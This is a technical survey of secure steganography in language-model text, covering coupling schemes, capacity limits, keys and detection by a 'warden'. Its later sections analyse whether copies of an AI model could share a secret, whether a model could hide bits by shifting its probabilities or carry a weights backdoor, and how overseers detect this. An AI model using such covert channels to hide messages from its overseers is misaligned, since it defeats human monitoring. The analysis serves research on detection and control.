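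*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) proves by induction that the steps together always form one large coupling. Given the tokens so far, the belief is the true distribution of the block for anyone who doesn't know the ciphertext. Averaging Alice's draw over that belief gives the column sums of the current table, which are the model's probabilities for the next token. This holds at every token, so the whole text has the probability the model gives it, however crude the tables are.

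The warden can compute the same beliefs, because they depend only on the text, the model and the block size. From them he can recover the ciphertext, which looks like random bits to anyone without the key. But he can also see when the beliefs become nearly certain. In the published experiment, Alice stops as soon as every belief has less than 0.1 bits of entropy, so the warden could check whether a letter ends exactly then, as he could with Meteor. Fixing the length in advance removes this clue, but some messages may then be incomplete when the text ends.

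### The experiment

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested iMEC on five covers. Two were text from GPT-2, one restricted to the 40 most likely tokens and the other using a 90 percent cut-off. The other three were speech from the audio model WaveRNN, small pictures from Image Transformer, and uniform noise with 40 possible values. They sent random 80-bit ciphertexts and did 1,000 runs for each setting.

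"Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling" compares iMEC with arithmetic coding, Meteor and *adaptive dynamic grouping* (ADG). ADG sorts the tokens into groups of nearly equal probability, uses the message to select a group, and draws a token from that group. In the one-bit table above, the groups are perfectly balanced. Usually they aren't, because ADG can't split a token between two groups, so the distribution of the text differs from that of the cover.

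iMEC's measured KL divergence never exceeded numerical rounding error. The divergences for arithmetic coding and ADG were many orders of magnitude larger. Meteor's divergence was relatively low on uniform noise but higher on the realistic covers, and the divergence of its reordered version became infinite on WaveRNN.

With 20-bit blocks, iMEC used a larger share of the entropy to carry the message than any other method on GPT-2, WaveRNN and Image Transformer, even though it alone had to match the cover exactly. ADG was the most efficient method on uniform noise and the least efficient everywhere else. About 3 percent of the runs with arithmetic coding and Meteor appeared to loop endlessly. The results exclude these runs, which if anything makes those two methods look better than they are.

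One of the paper's headline figures, that 30 seconds of WaveRNN speech could hide 225 kilobytes, looks wrong. At 24,000 samples a second and 0.35 bits of entropy per sample, 30 seconds contain about 252 kilobits, or 32 kilobytes. If the intended unit was kilobits, the figure fits an efficiency of about 89 percent.

Later tests on GPT-2 with its full vocabulary reversed the ranking. Wang and colleagues and Yan and Murawaki measured the following:

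| Method | Entropy used (Wang and colleagues) | Entropy used (Yan and Murawaki) | Bits per second (Wang and colleagues) | Bits per second (Yan and Murawaki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMEC | 68.9% | 71.4% | 2.1 | 27.3 |
| Meteor, reordered | 85.2% | 82.1% | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| ADG | 90.0% | 81.6% | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Arithmetic coding | 99.6% | 99.8% | 647 | 1,025 |
| SparSamp | 97.4% | 96.8% | 755 | 1,268 |

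The theorem about minimum-entropy couplings concerns the best table for the whole message, but iMEC builds an approximate table for one block at a time, so the theorem doesn't rule out this result. When Bob has only 1 bit of uncertainty left about a block, a GPT-2 token with 6 bits of entropy can give him at most 1 bit of information about it. The differences in vocabulary, message length and settings between the tests probably matter as well.

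### What a measured divergence says about Meteor

Meteor claims only computational security, so a nonzero divergence doesn't in principle contradict its claim. With a short key, the exact divergence can even be infinite, as in the earlier example of a 128-bit seed.

But no experiment with 1,000 texts could detect a divergence of that kind. If a test on an ordinary computer finds a real difference between stegotext and cover in an afternoon, the warden can find it too, so the program that produced the text isn't computationally secure either. The fault then lies in the program's cut-offs and rounding, and Meteor's pseudorandom generator may still be sound.

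The measurements may also be unreliable. For the reordered version of Meteor on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues report about 0.000001 bits per token, and Yan and Murawaki report 0.041. The warden would need about 9 million tokens to gather 10 bits of evidence by the first figure, and about 240 by the second. The estimator alone can produce a figure well above zero, as it did when Kaptchuk and colleagues used it on ordinary random samples.

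iMEC's near-zero result also does not make it perfectly secure in ordinary use. The test ciphertexts were random bits, and with a short key iMEC, like the other schemes, is computationally secure at best. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) counts Meteor and Discop as the only practical schemes that meet the computational definition. It says that the coupling scheme is probably secure too, but that nobody has rigorously proved its security or correctness.

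The usual reduction answers the security part of this objection, because the coupling theorem applies once the ciphertext is truly random, but the part about correctness is harder to answer.

### Errors, running time and later versions

Bob's final answer is a best guess, so iMEC can't guarantee any fixed error rate, as Pang and Bai point out. They also warn of possible dead cycles. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found fewer than one wrong bit in a million with the stopping threshold of 0.1 bits. A belief split 98.7 to 1.3 percent has just 0.1 bits of entropy, so the threshold alone would allow many more errors, and most beliefs evidently end much closer to certainty.

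A lower threshold makes errors rarer and texts longer. Alice can also run Bob's decoder before she sends anything. If she discards the texts that fail to decode, the distribution changes by a total variation distance of at most the failure rate.

Running time is the bigger practical problem. A 20-bit block has about a million possible values, and Alice has to couple them with the vocabulary again for every token. In the original tests, coupling took about a tenth as long as GPT-2 needed to compute its probabilities for 10-bit blocks, about as long for 16-bit blocks, and about ten times as long for 20-bit blocks. Wang and colleagues used the full vocabulary and measured 2 seconds per token, nearly 300 times as long as the model took.

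Sokota and colleagues (2024) recover some of the wasted entropy with a technique called *merging*. In the one-bit table, Alice hides a 0 by sending either a or d, and her choice between them gives Bob no information. Merging treats a and d as one item in the first coupling. If Alice draws that item, she uses a second coupling to choose between a and d, and this choice carries information about another block. In a test with 10 bytes of ciphertext and GPT-2, iMEC without merging became much less efficient as the number of blocks grew, and merging removed most of the loss.

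The same paper extends the method to messages that are not uniformly random, such as English sentences. Its algorithm, *ARIMEC*, arranges all possible messages in a tree, with one branch for each possible next character. It keeps a guess at how the message begins and couples each token with three possibilities: the guess is right and the message continues in a particular way, the guess is right and the message ends there, or the guess is wrong. If the guess becomes likely to be wrong, the algorithm goes back up the tree. In tests it usually examined only one or two points in the tree per token, but Sokota and colleagues have no proof that the search is always fast.

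ARIMEC offers little for encrypted messages, because their bits are already uniform and independent. The older method reached a lower joint entropy on them, though ARIMEC made fewer decoding errors. ARIMEC is more useful when Alice skips encryption. When Sokota and colleagues hid one GPT-2 text inside another, it carried far more information than a method that treated all secret texts as equally likely. But without encryption the warden can decode the letter too, as with the unencrypted scheme of Ziegler and colleagues, and a plan to meet at the fence is not a typical GPT-2 sample.

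Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, proves that for any fixed ε above zero, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a coupling whose entropy is within ε bits of the minimum. The algorithm rounds the probabilities to a limited set of values, works down from the largest, and splits large entries in half until they are close in size to the entries they have to match.

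This settles the open question of whether losing some fixed fraction of a bit is unavoidable. It doesn't yet help Alice, because the algorithm is too slow. Its running time is n raised to a power, where n is the number of entries in each distribution. For two distributions and ε = 0.1, the formula in Compton's theorem puts that power at around 6 billion, before an unspecified constant factor.

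## How many bits a text can carry

A perfectly secure scheme can hide at most as many bits as its cover has entropy, and the best recent schemes come close to that limit. The length of Alice's letters therefore now depends more on the choice of cover than on the choice of encoder.

### The entropy ceiling

Suppose Alice hides n uniformly random bits M in a text S, using a key K that tells nobody anything about M. Bob recovers M from S and K without error. For any fixed key, different messages must therefore lead to different texts, so the text has at least n bits of entropy even for somebody who knows the key:

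n ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

The second step holds because learning the key can't increase uncertainty on average. The last step follows from perfect security, since the stegotext and the cover C have the same distribution and therefore the same entropy. If the number of hidden bits varies from text to text, the same bound applies to its average. For 100 tokens of the four-token model, the bound is about 185 bits.

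A short key hardly changes this. The warden can compute log₂(1/P) for any letter, where P is the letter's probability under the model. The average must be almost the same for stegotexts as for innocent texts, or he could use the difference to detect stegotexts. A distribution's entropy never exceeds its average of log₂(1/P), whichever model P comes from, so the stegotext can't have noticeably more entropy than the cover.

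Ryabko and Ryabko show that Alice can approach the ceiling without knowing any probabilities, if the draws are independent. Their scheme of swapping two tokens carries 0.35 bits per token in the four-token model. In the general version, Alice draws a longer block, numbers all its rearrangements, which are equally probable, and sends the one whose number encodes her bits. A block of four a's, three b's, two c's and one d has 12,600 rearrangements, so it can carry about 13.6 bits, or 1.36 per token. A block of 100 tokens in the same proportions can carry 1.75 bits per token. Because the number of rearrangements is rarely a power of two, the scheme loses up to 2 bits per block on average, but the loss per token shrinks as blocks grow.

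High entropy doesn't guarantee a usable scheme. Ryabko and Ryabko also construct covers that have nearly one bit of entropy per symbol but no short description, and any perfectly secure scheme with a steady rate on these covers needs a program of exponential length. A language model is itself a manageable description of its output, so this obstacle doesn't apply to text sampled from one.

Bob also receives characters, not tokens. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, note that "mistrust" can be one token or the two tokens "mis" and "trust". If Bob has only the visible text, the number of hidden bits is limited by the entropy of that text, which is lower than the entropy of the tokens. If the single token has probability 0.3 and the pair 0.1, the choice between them contributes 0.32 bits of entropy on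 average, none of which Bob can recover. An earlier method, SyncPool, lost more capacity than this because it hid nothing in the choice within any group of tokens where one begins with another. Feng and colleagues hide bits in those choices whenever the visible text eventually shows which token was chosen. They report rates more than 160 percent higher in English and 25 percent higher in Chinese, with the largest gains when many tokens are allowed.

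### Why some schemes stop at the min-entropy

Imagine a scheme that sends exactly k bits with every token, which Bob must read immediately. For any value of the shared random number, the 2ᵏ possible messages need separate tokens, so at most one message can use the likeliest token. Averaged over the messages, that token appears at most once in 2ᵏ times. Perfect security requires it to appear with its full probability p, and therefore

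k ≤ log₂(1/p),

which is the min-entropy.

Entropy can be much larger than min-entropy. If one token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 6 bits and the min-entropy is 1 bit. Basic Discop varies k, but clashes over the most likely token still limit its rate. On GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured 2.31 bits per token for this version, out of 5.90 bits of entropy. The version with a Huffman tree reached 5.58 bits per token because it lets rare tokens carry more bits than common ones. SparSamp, range coding and list decoding avoid the limit by letting Bob wait for later tokens.

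Chat models make the problem worse because they are often almost certain of the next token. Pang and Bai compare the rates that various proofs guarantee for an average entropy H. Meteor's guaranteed rate is ½H − ½, which is negative when H is 0.8 bits, so its proof guarantees nothing at that entropy. At the same entropy, *Shifting-Merging* guarantees ⅔H − ⅕, or 0.33 bits, and list decoding with a million candidates guarantees about 0.78 bits for a long message at a security parameter of 128.

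### Measured rates

The following table gives results from 2025 and 2026, with rates and entropies in bits per token. For the two papers by Pang and Bai, speed is the rate divided by the reported time per token.

| Source | Model and cover | Scheme | Entropy | Rate | Entropy used | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, web text, full vocabulary | Rotated range coding | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100.0% | 1,555 |
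| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, same | SparSamp | 5.93 | 5.74 | 96.8% | 1,268 |
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, same | Discop with tree | 5.86 | 5.58 | 95.2% | 44 |
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, same | Basic Discop | 5.90 | 2.31 | 39.3% | 218 |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3b, same | Rotated range coding | 4.67 | 4.70 | 100.7% | 750 |
| Yan and Murawaki | Llama-2-7b, same | Rotated range coding | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101.4% | 146 |
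| Yan and Murawaki | Llama-2-7b, same | SparSamp | 3.44 | 3.38 | 98.1% | 326 |
| Pang and Bai (2026) | Mistral v0.3, chat, full vocabulary | List decoding | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98.4% | 15 |
| Pang and Bai (2026) | Qwen2, same | List decoding | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99.1% | 31 |
| Pang and Bai (2026) | Llama 3, same | List decoding | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99.2% | 13 |
| Pang and Bai (2026) | Llama 3, same | SparSamp | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93.2% | 11 |
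| Pang and Bai (2026) | Llama 3, same | Meteor, reordered | 0.67 | 0.37 | 54.2% | 6 |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Llama 3, English questions, full vocabulary | Seeded sampling | 0.70 | 0.66 | 93.5% | 21 |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Llama 3, Chinese social media, full vocabulary | Seeded sampling | 1.43 | 1.26 | 92.2% | 40 |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Qwen2, Chinese social media, full vocabulary | Seeded sampling | 3.73 | 3.49 | 93.9% | 117 |
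| *Shifting-Merging* | Llama 2, top 100 tokens | Shifting-Merging, reordered | 2.41 | 2.37 | 98.4% | 51 |
| *Shifting-Merging* | Mistral, top 100 tokens | Shifting-Merging, reordered | 1.60 | 1.40 | 87.4% | 29 |

All the full-vocabulary tests used temperature 1. Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages in continuations of the first ten words of web texts, while Pang and Bai used chat models' answers to prompts.

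Rows from the same source with the same model and cover are directly comparable. Comparisons between papers are much weaker, even when the settings look alike. Pang and Bai tested SparSamp in both of their papers on Llama 3 with English prompts, at temperature 1 and with the full vocabulary. It used 81.8 percent of the entropy in one paper and 93.2 percent in the other, so a gap of ten percentage points between two papers is weak evidence that one scheme is better. The papers also calculate this share differently. Yan and Murawaki divide the rate by the average entropy, while Pang and Bai's 2026 paper divides the number of hidden bits by the information in the text the model actually produced.

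The shares above 100 percent are consistent with the ceiling. Yan and Murawaki attribute them to chance in a finite sample. The stopping rule may also contribute, because Bob learns something from where Alice ends her text, and the entropy of the tokens doesn't include that information. This would matter most for short messages, and on Llama-2-7b the share falls from 102.0 percent for 32-bit messages to 100.04 percent for 8,192-bit ones.

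Speed depends heavily on the model and the graphics processor. Rotated range coding writes about 260 tokens a second on GPT-2 and 40 on Llama-2-7b, and each Llama token also carries fewer bits. Speed also falls as messages get longer, because the scheme treats the whole message as one number. On GPT-2, it drops from 1,555 bits per second for 128-bit messages to 605 for 8,192-bit ones.

### What determines the entropy

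A model's *log loss* is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gives to the token that comes next in human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of its output equals this loss. Among calibrated models, one that predicts worse has higher loss and therefore more entropy, so Alice can hide more bits per token.

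Real models are only roughly calibrated. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy per word drifts from its starting level as GPT-2 and an older kind of network, the LSTM, write more text. Cao and colleagues tested four newer model families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. The models were mainly *base models*, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each of 5,000 human texts per dataset, each model received 128 tokens and continued the text up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

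The entropy began close to the loss and then climbed above it. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes draws a token it hardly saw in training, which disrupts the text that follows. Alice can hide more bits per token as her letter gets longer, but only because the letter becomes less coherent.

For prose, larger models drifted almost as fast as small ones. In the two newest families, the excess of entropy over loss shrank roughly as the model's size to the power −0.13. At that rate, a 72-billion-parameter model would still have about half the excess of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. In the two older families, the excess barely changed with size. The small model has the higher loss and at least as much excess, so Alice still has the expected advantage despite the imperfect calibration. For programs, the excess fell faster with size, with an exponent of about −0.35 in the newest families.

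Yan and Murawaki's ordinary samples fit this pattern. With the same kind of opening words, temperature 1 and the full vocabulary, they measured 5.86 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.59 for OPT-1.3b and 3.46 for Llama-2-7b. The three models also differ in training data, and Llama 2 divides text into different tokens, so the drop can't be attributed to size alone.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, has a stronger effect. Cao and colleagues found that it lowers entropy while raising the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models have too little entropy. For these models, the loss overstates how many bits a text can carry. In Pang and Bai's 2026 tests, ordinary chat answers had only 0.62 bits per token with Llama 3, 0.82 with Mistral and 1.56 with Qwen2.

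The prompt can affect entropy as much as the choice of model does. When Pang and Bai switched from English questions to Chinese social-media prompts, the entropy of ordinary samples rose from 0.95 to 2.20 bits for Mistral, from 2.08 to 3.57 for Qwen2, and from 0.69 to 1.33 for Llama 3.

Lower temperatures and truncation also reduce the number of bits a text can carry, as they did in the four-token model. Truncation has much less effect when it removes only very unlikely tokens. With Llama 2, *Shifting-Merging* found that entropy increased slightly when truncation kept 400 tokens instead of 100. Alice can't simply raise the temperature to fit in more bits, because innocent letters would have to use the same setting.

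*Shifting-Merging* suggests that newer models have less entropy. Its evidence is thin, because Llama 2 had the most entropy of its three models but was the second to be released.

### A key and a page

Suppose Alice wants to send either a 128-bit encryption key or a 500-word page of about 3,000 characters. The page takes 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, or 3,000 bits if she first compresses it to one bit per character.

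| Hiddentext | Bits | Tokens at 0.5 bits each | Tokens at 1 bit each | Tokens at 3 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 128 | 256 | 128 | 43 |
| Page, compressed | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Page, uncompressed | 24,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |

A token is about three quarters of a word, so the key fits into fewer than 200 words even at the lowest rate. At that rate, the uncompressed page would need 36,000 words of cover, or 72 pages. The compressed page would need nine pages at the same rate, or a page and a half at 3 bits per token.

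Alice can also use a language model as the compressor. If the same calibrated model compresses the page and writes the cover, each token of the page shrinks to the model's log loss per token, and each token of cover carries the same number of bits, so one page hides in roughly one page of cover. She needs less cover if she compresses with a strong model and hides the result in the output of a weak one. If the strong model has a loss of 2 bits per token, her page of about 670 tokens becomes 1,340 bits, which fit into 268 tokens of a cover with 5 bits of entropy per token.

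## The shared secret and control of the random draw

To reach these rates, Alice must share a secret with Bob that the warden lacks, and she must control the random number that picks each token. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, describes the usual arrangement, in which Bob can extract the message with the secret key and nobody without the key can tell the text from the model's ordinary output.

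### Steganography without a secret

If Bob has no secret, the warden can run Bob's decoder himself. In the chosen-hiddentext game, the warden picks an 8-bit message at random, submits it, and accuses Alice if the decoder returns that message. The decoder nearly always returns it when given a stegotext. When given an innocent letter, its output is independent of the warden's choice, so it matches with probability at most 1/256. The warden's advantage is therefore about 99.6 percent, and he does no more computation than Bob would.

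In public-key steganography, Bob generates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret, even from Alice. This still fails against a warden with unlimited computing power, who can run the key generator on every possible random input until it produces Bob's public key. The private key generated with it lets the warden decode as well as Bob can. Von Ahn and Hopper's scheme in *Public Key Steganography* relies on the warden having too little computing power to finish that search. Alice encrypts her message with Bob's public key, then hides the encrypted bits by rejection sampling with a public function. Kaptchuk and colleagues tried this scheme on GPT-2.

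Anyone can apply the function and collect the encrypted bits, but only Bob can decrypt them. To the warden they look like coin flips, which is also what he would get from an innocent letter. The ciphertext therefore has to look random, which is a stricter standard than usual, because an ordinary ciphertext can be secure and still have a recognizable form. For example, it might always be a number below a certain limit.

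The function must also be balanced. Von Ahn and Hopper prove that the warden's advantage is at most his advantage against the encryption plus the function's bias times the number of encrypted bits. For a 512-bit ciphertext and a bias of 0.001, that product is about 0.5. They reduce the bias by treating several documents as one. If Alice and Bob know the next-token distribution, they can avoid the bias by using a coupling, because a coupling encoder uses the key only for encryption and anyone can undo the rest. Discop and SparSamp are faster but need a shared stream of random numbers. Alice can start the letter with a coupling that hides an encrypted seed for Bob, then switch to one of them.

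A public key doesn't protect Bob if the warden can watch how he reacts. Suppose the warden replaces Alice's first token with another that encodes the same bit. Bob decodes the same message and acts on it, which reveals the hidden correspondence. In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin let the warden ask Bob to decode any text except the suspect one. Without that exception, no scheme could be secure, because the warden could submit the suspect text itself.

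### Agreeing on a key in front of the warden

Publishing a key may arouse suspicion. This is not a problem if Bob is a newspaper reporter who prints his key every day and only Alice, a government employee with a story to leak, has to avoid suspicion. If both must avoid it, they can agree on a key by hiding the exchange in innocent-looking letters.

Von Ahn and Hopper adapt the Diffie–Hellman key exchange for this purpose. Everyone knows a large prime P and a number g. Alice picks a secret exponent a and hides gᵃ mod P in a letter, and Bob does the same with his own exponent b. Each then combines the number they receive with their own exponent to get the same key. The warden can read both hidden numbers, but under a standard assumption he can't tell the key from a random one.

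The hidden numbers also have to look like random bits. Numbers below P aren't spread evenly over the bit strings of their length, so Alice tries new exponents until the leading bit of her number is 0. She then hides only the remaining bits, which are uniform. This takes at most two tries on average. With a 2,048-bit prime and one hidden bit per token, Alice and Bob each have to write about 1,500 words before the first secret message. Bob must also know that an exchange is under way. He can assume it is, and he and Alice can check afterwards by hiding short codes that only someone with the new key could compute.

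Both methods rely on a public function that Alice and Bob choose before the warden settles on the cover. *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the warden can choose the cover afterwards, every scheme fails on some cover with high min-entropy. If the scheme uses a public function, the warden could pick a cover on which that function always returns 0.

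They find a way around this for one cover. In their setting, a government makes everyone use its own encryption scheme, holds all the keys and reads every message. Alice and Bob begin by sending ordinary encrypted messages. They compare each pair of consecutive ciphertexts as numbers, and record a 1 if the first is larger and a 0 otherwise. The comparison doesn't use the decryption key, so if the encryption is secure, the two ciphertexts look like independent encryptions of the same message, and either is equally likely to be larger. The government can compute the same bits, but it has already fixed its encryption scheme. Alice and Bob can therefore use the bits to select a new public function, run a hidden key exchange with it, and then send their hidden messages. *Crypto Wars in Secure Messaging*, by Giustolisi, Lenzini and colleagues (2025), addresses a similar problem for the messaging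 service Signal, with covert channels that survive the leak of the users' keys.

Schemes that read the next-token distribution don't have this weakness, because Alice and Bob build a new table for every token. A warden who controls the prompt can still limit these schemes by choosing one that leaves almost no entropy in the model's output.

### Do two copies of one model share a secret?

Two copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes its probabilities. If nobody else has them, the weights can serve as a shared secret because both copies can derive the same key from them.

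A warden who holds the weights can derive that key too. He can run a third copy, give it everything the receiving copy would get, including the instructions and the earlier correspondence, and see what it does with the suspect text. He doesn't need to know where the key is or how the copies use it. Von Ahn and Hopper don't allow their warden to have Alice's text decoded with its original history, because he would detect the message at once. A warden with a copy of the receiver can do this as often as he likes.

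His test works only if he can run the decoder in practice. If the receiving copy acts on the message only much later, or only in circumstances he doesn't reproduce, the third copy's output may look normal. The two copies might also have something the third lacks, such as a private memory or an instruction from outside. That would be a real shared secret, though it wouldn't come from the weights.

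A hidden key exchange could in principle create a new secret between the copies, but each copy would need a random exponent that the warden can't see. If he records every random number and every intermediate result, he has the exponents too.

A model with only the public key in its weights could hide messages for a person who holds the private key. Neither a warden with access to the weights nor a second copy of the model could read them. Von Ahn and Hopper describe a similar backdoor for steganography software, which nobody could detect from the software's inputs and outputs. A warden who can also inspect the program has more evidence to examine.

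### Who picks the token

In ordinary use, a language model produces probabilities, and separate software generates the random number and picks the token. Nearly all the schemes so far work in this sampling step. Wang and colleagues describe SparSamp as a replacement for the sampling component that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and Pang and Bai's scheme influences the draw only through the seed. In these schemes, the sender is whoever runs the sampling software.

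A language model computes the probabilities of the next token, and the sampler then draws a random number to pick one. For given weights and a given context, the probabilities are the same every time, apart from small numerical differences. A model that has no control over the sampler can't choose the random number, so it can hide a bit only by outputting different probabilities than it otherwise would.

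*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives a simple formula for such a change. It treats the response as a string of bits, where p is the probability that the next bit should be 1. To hide a 0, the scheme lowers p by the smaller of p and 1 − p, and to hide a 1 it raises p by the same amount:

| Original probability of a 1 | When hiding a 0 | When hiding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
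| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The average of the last two columns is the original probability, so the text looks normal if the hidden bits look random. The scheme uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code to make them look random. But anyone who can read the probabilities and knows that the original was 0.3 will immediately notice a 0 or a 0.6.

The one-bit coupling for the four-token model has the same property. To hide a 0, a model that controls only its probabilities would have to assign 0.8 to token a, 0.2 to d, and 0 to b and c. A sampler could leave the visible probabilities at their usual 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and choose a draw that encodes the 0.

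### The gap for one particular key

A scheme's output can have exactly the same distribution as the cover when averaged over all possible keys, but a different distribution under the particular key that Alice and Bob share. We can calculate this difference.

Fix the key and the context, and let C(s) be the probability of text s under the cover distribution. Suppose that the scheme satisfies two conditions. If all 2ᵐ possible messages were equally likely, the text would follow C exactly. Decoding is also exact, so each text s can come from only one message, x(s). If f(s|x) is the probability that the encoder turns message x into text s, these conditions give

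C(s) = 2⁻ᵐ f(s|x(s)).

Real messages are seldom equally likely. Let π(x) be the probability of message x, given the context. The probability of text s is then

Q(s) = π(x(s)) f(s|x(s)) = 2ᵐ π(x(s)) C(s).

Each text Alice sends therefore has log₂(Q(s)/C(s)) = m − log₂(1/π(x(s))). The average of log₂(1/π) is H, the entropy of the message given the context, and so

D(Q‖C) = m − H.

This is the KL divergence from stegotext to cover. The divergence in the other direction depends on the whole distribution of messages and is infinite if some message is impossible.

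Both conditions hold for the one-bit coupling when the key is a one-time pad. Suppose that the pad bit is 0, so the ciphertext is the same as the message:

| Probability that the message is 0 | H (bits) | a | b | c | d | Gap, 1 − H (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

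With a pad bit of 1, the last row becomes 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c, and the gap is again one bit. A warden who doesn't know the pad gives each pad bit a probability of one half. The two distributions then average to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so he learns nothing from a single text.

The phrase "given the context" matters because a 128-bit message may look unpredictable on its own but be a fixed function of the prompt. In that case, H is zero and the gap is the full 128 bits. The same formula later gives a limit on how much a capable model can hide while writing like a weaker one.

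### How much key the gap requires

The formula also gives the minimum length of the key. If the average over all keys equals C exactly, the average gap is the mutual information between the text and the key, which can't exceed the key's length. A perfectly secure scheme of this type therefore needs at least m − H bits of key. With no key, the message must be uniformly random, as it was in the token-swapping scheme of Ryabko and Ryabko. Horel and colleagues observe the same of schemes with a public function.

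A pad used with a coupling meets this minimum for a message that the warden already knows, using one key bit per hidden bit. Schemes for covers with unknown probabilities need more. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) shortens the key for rejection sampling by using the fact that Alice evaluates the secret function at most twice per token. The function has to look random only at those points, and a fairly short key can select one that does. For long messages, the key has about two bits per token of text. By the paper's formula, the four-token model needs about 15 tokens, and so about 30 key bits, for each hidden bit. The number of key bits per hidden bit stays constant as messages grow, which the paper's later version, *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication* (2015), calls asymptotically optimal.

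### Schemes with a different gap

Decoding isn't always exact. In two-draw rejection sampling, let *miss* be the probability that an ordinary draw has the wrong bit. Kiayias and colleagues show that under a fixed function, Alice sends a token of probability p with probability p(1 + miss) if its bit is right, and p × miss if it is wrong. With the function that assigns 0 to token a and 1 to the others, hiding a 0 creates a gap of about 0.17 bits, and hiding a 1 creates a gap of about 0.20. The average, 0.18, is also the number of bits that the token conveys to Bob, because whenever uniformly random messages reproduce the cover under a fixed key, the average gap for known messages equals the information that the text carries about the message. Sending less reliable bits therefore reduces the gap only by conveying less information.

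In Discop, the key also supplies the random draw, so even random messages don't reproduce the cover under a fixed key. If the shared number is 0.62, for example, the first token can only be b or a. Without private randomness, the average gap is the entropy of the cover minus H, which is at least m − H because of the entropy ceiling. For one random bit in the basic version of Discop, the gap is 1.85 − 1 = 0.85 bits. This gap matters if the same shared number comes up again, but it doesn't weaken Discop against a warden who sees only one text per shared number.

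### A warden who reads the probabilities

If Alice runs the sampler, reading the model's probabilities doesn't help the warden. They are genuine, and her message affects only the draw.

If the sender is the model, the warden can compare its probabilities with the cover distribution at every token. He doesn't have to gather evidence over many texts, because he can see any shift larger than the numerical error directly in the probabilities. The key doesn't hide the shift, because it determines whether he sees 0.8 for token a or 0.6 for token b, and both differ from the cover distribution.

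He needs an independent source for the original probabilities. If he defines innocent text only by the suspect model, the model's shifted probabilities are the cover distribution, and he has nothing to compare them with.

### A warden who reruns the context

Another warden can't see the probabilities but can run the sender again from the same context. Suppose the key and message stay the same and Alice uses the one-bit coupling. Then either every run gives a or d, or every run gives b or c. The warden learns only which pair to expect from the first run, and each later run adds one bit of evidence that Alice is hiding a message. After 11 runs he has 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

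Longer messages are even easier to detect, as they were when Alice reused a pad in the token-swapping scheme. If she sends the same message twice with the same key, Meteor and Discop produce exactly the same text both times. With couplings, her private coin flips may produce two quite different letters, but both decode to the same ciphertext.

Alice can defeat this test by using fresh state for every run. If a counter selects a new part of the pad each time, each text follows the cover distribution independently of the others, and the warden learns no more from a thousand reruns than from one. In the definition of Hopper and colleagues, the rule against repeating a state protects this independence.

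The counter has to come from somewhere, and Bob must know its value. Hopper and colleagues give a method that needs no memory. Alice draws the opening of the letter in the ordinary way, without hiding anything in it, and a keyed function turns the opening into a counter for the rest. Reruns are then safe unless two of them produce the same counter. For q runs, this adds at most

½q(q − 1) × (2^(−d/2) + 2^(−h))

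to the warden's advantage, where d is the length of the counter in bits and h is the min-entropy of the opening. With a 128-bit counter, an opening of 50 tokens from the four-token model and 1,000 runs, the addition is about 3 in 100 trillion.

In principle, a sender that consists only of the model could use the same method, since the sampler's earlier choices are part of the context for later tokens. But the method fails if the warden can restart the sender from a point after the opening, because the same opening always gives the same counter. Backes and Cachin assume that senders can restart their source of cover text from any earlier point, and note that this would be hard with an email conversation between people. A language model is easy to restart, because a warden who controls the software can restore the whole context, including the opening, and any other memory the sender has.

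### A warden who controls or checks the random numbers

Seeing the random numbers afterwards doesn't help the warden much, because a number that Alice constructed from her encrypted message is just as uniform as one drawn at random. Horel and colleagues make this point about the random numbers used in encryption. The government in their model may be able to recover all of these numbers, but the hidden channel still works because the sender chose them.

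The warden has to make sure Alice didn't choose the random numbers. He can supply each number himself and then recompute the token from that number and the model's probabilities. If he supplies 0.62, the token must be b, and Alice can't hide anything in the draw.

She may object that the warden could then choose her words. To prevent this, she can first commit to a number without revealing it. The warden then announces his number, and the sampler uses the fractional part of their sum. This result is uniform if either of them chose a uniform number independently of the other.

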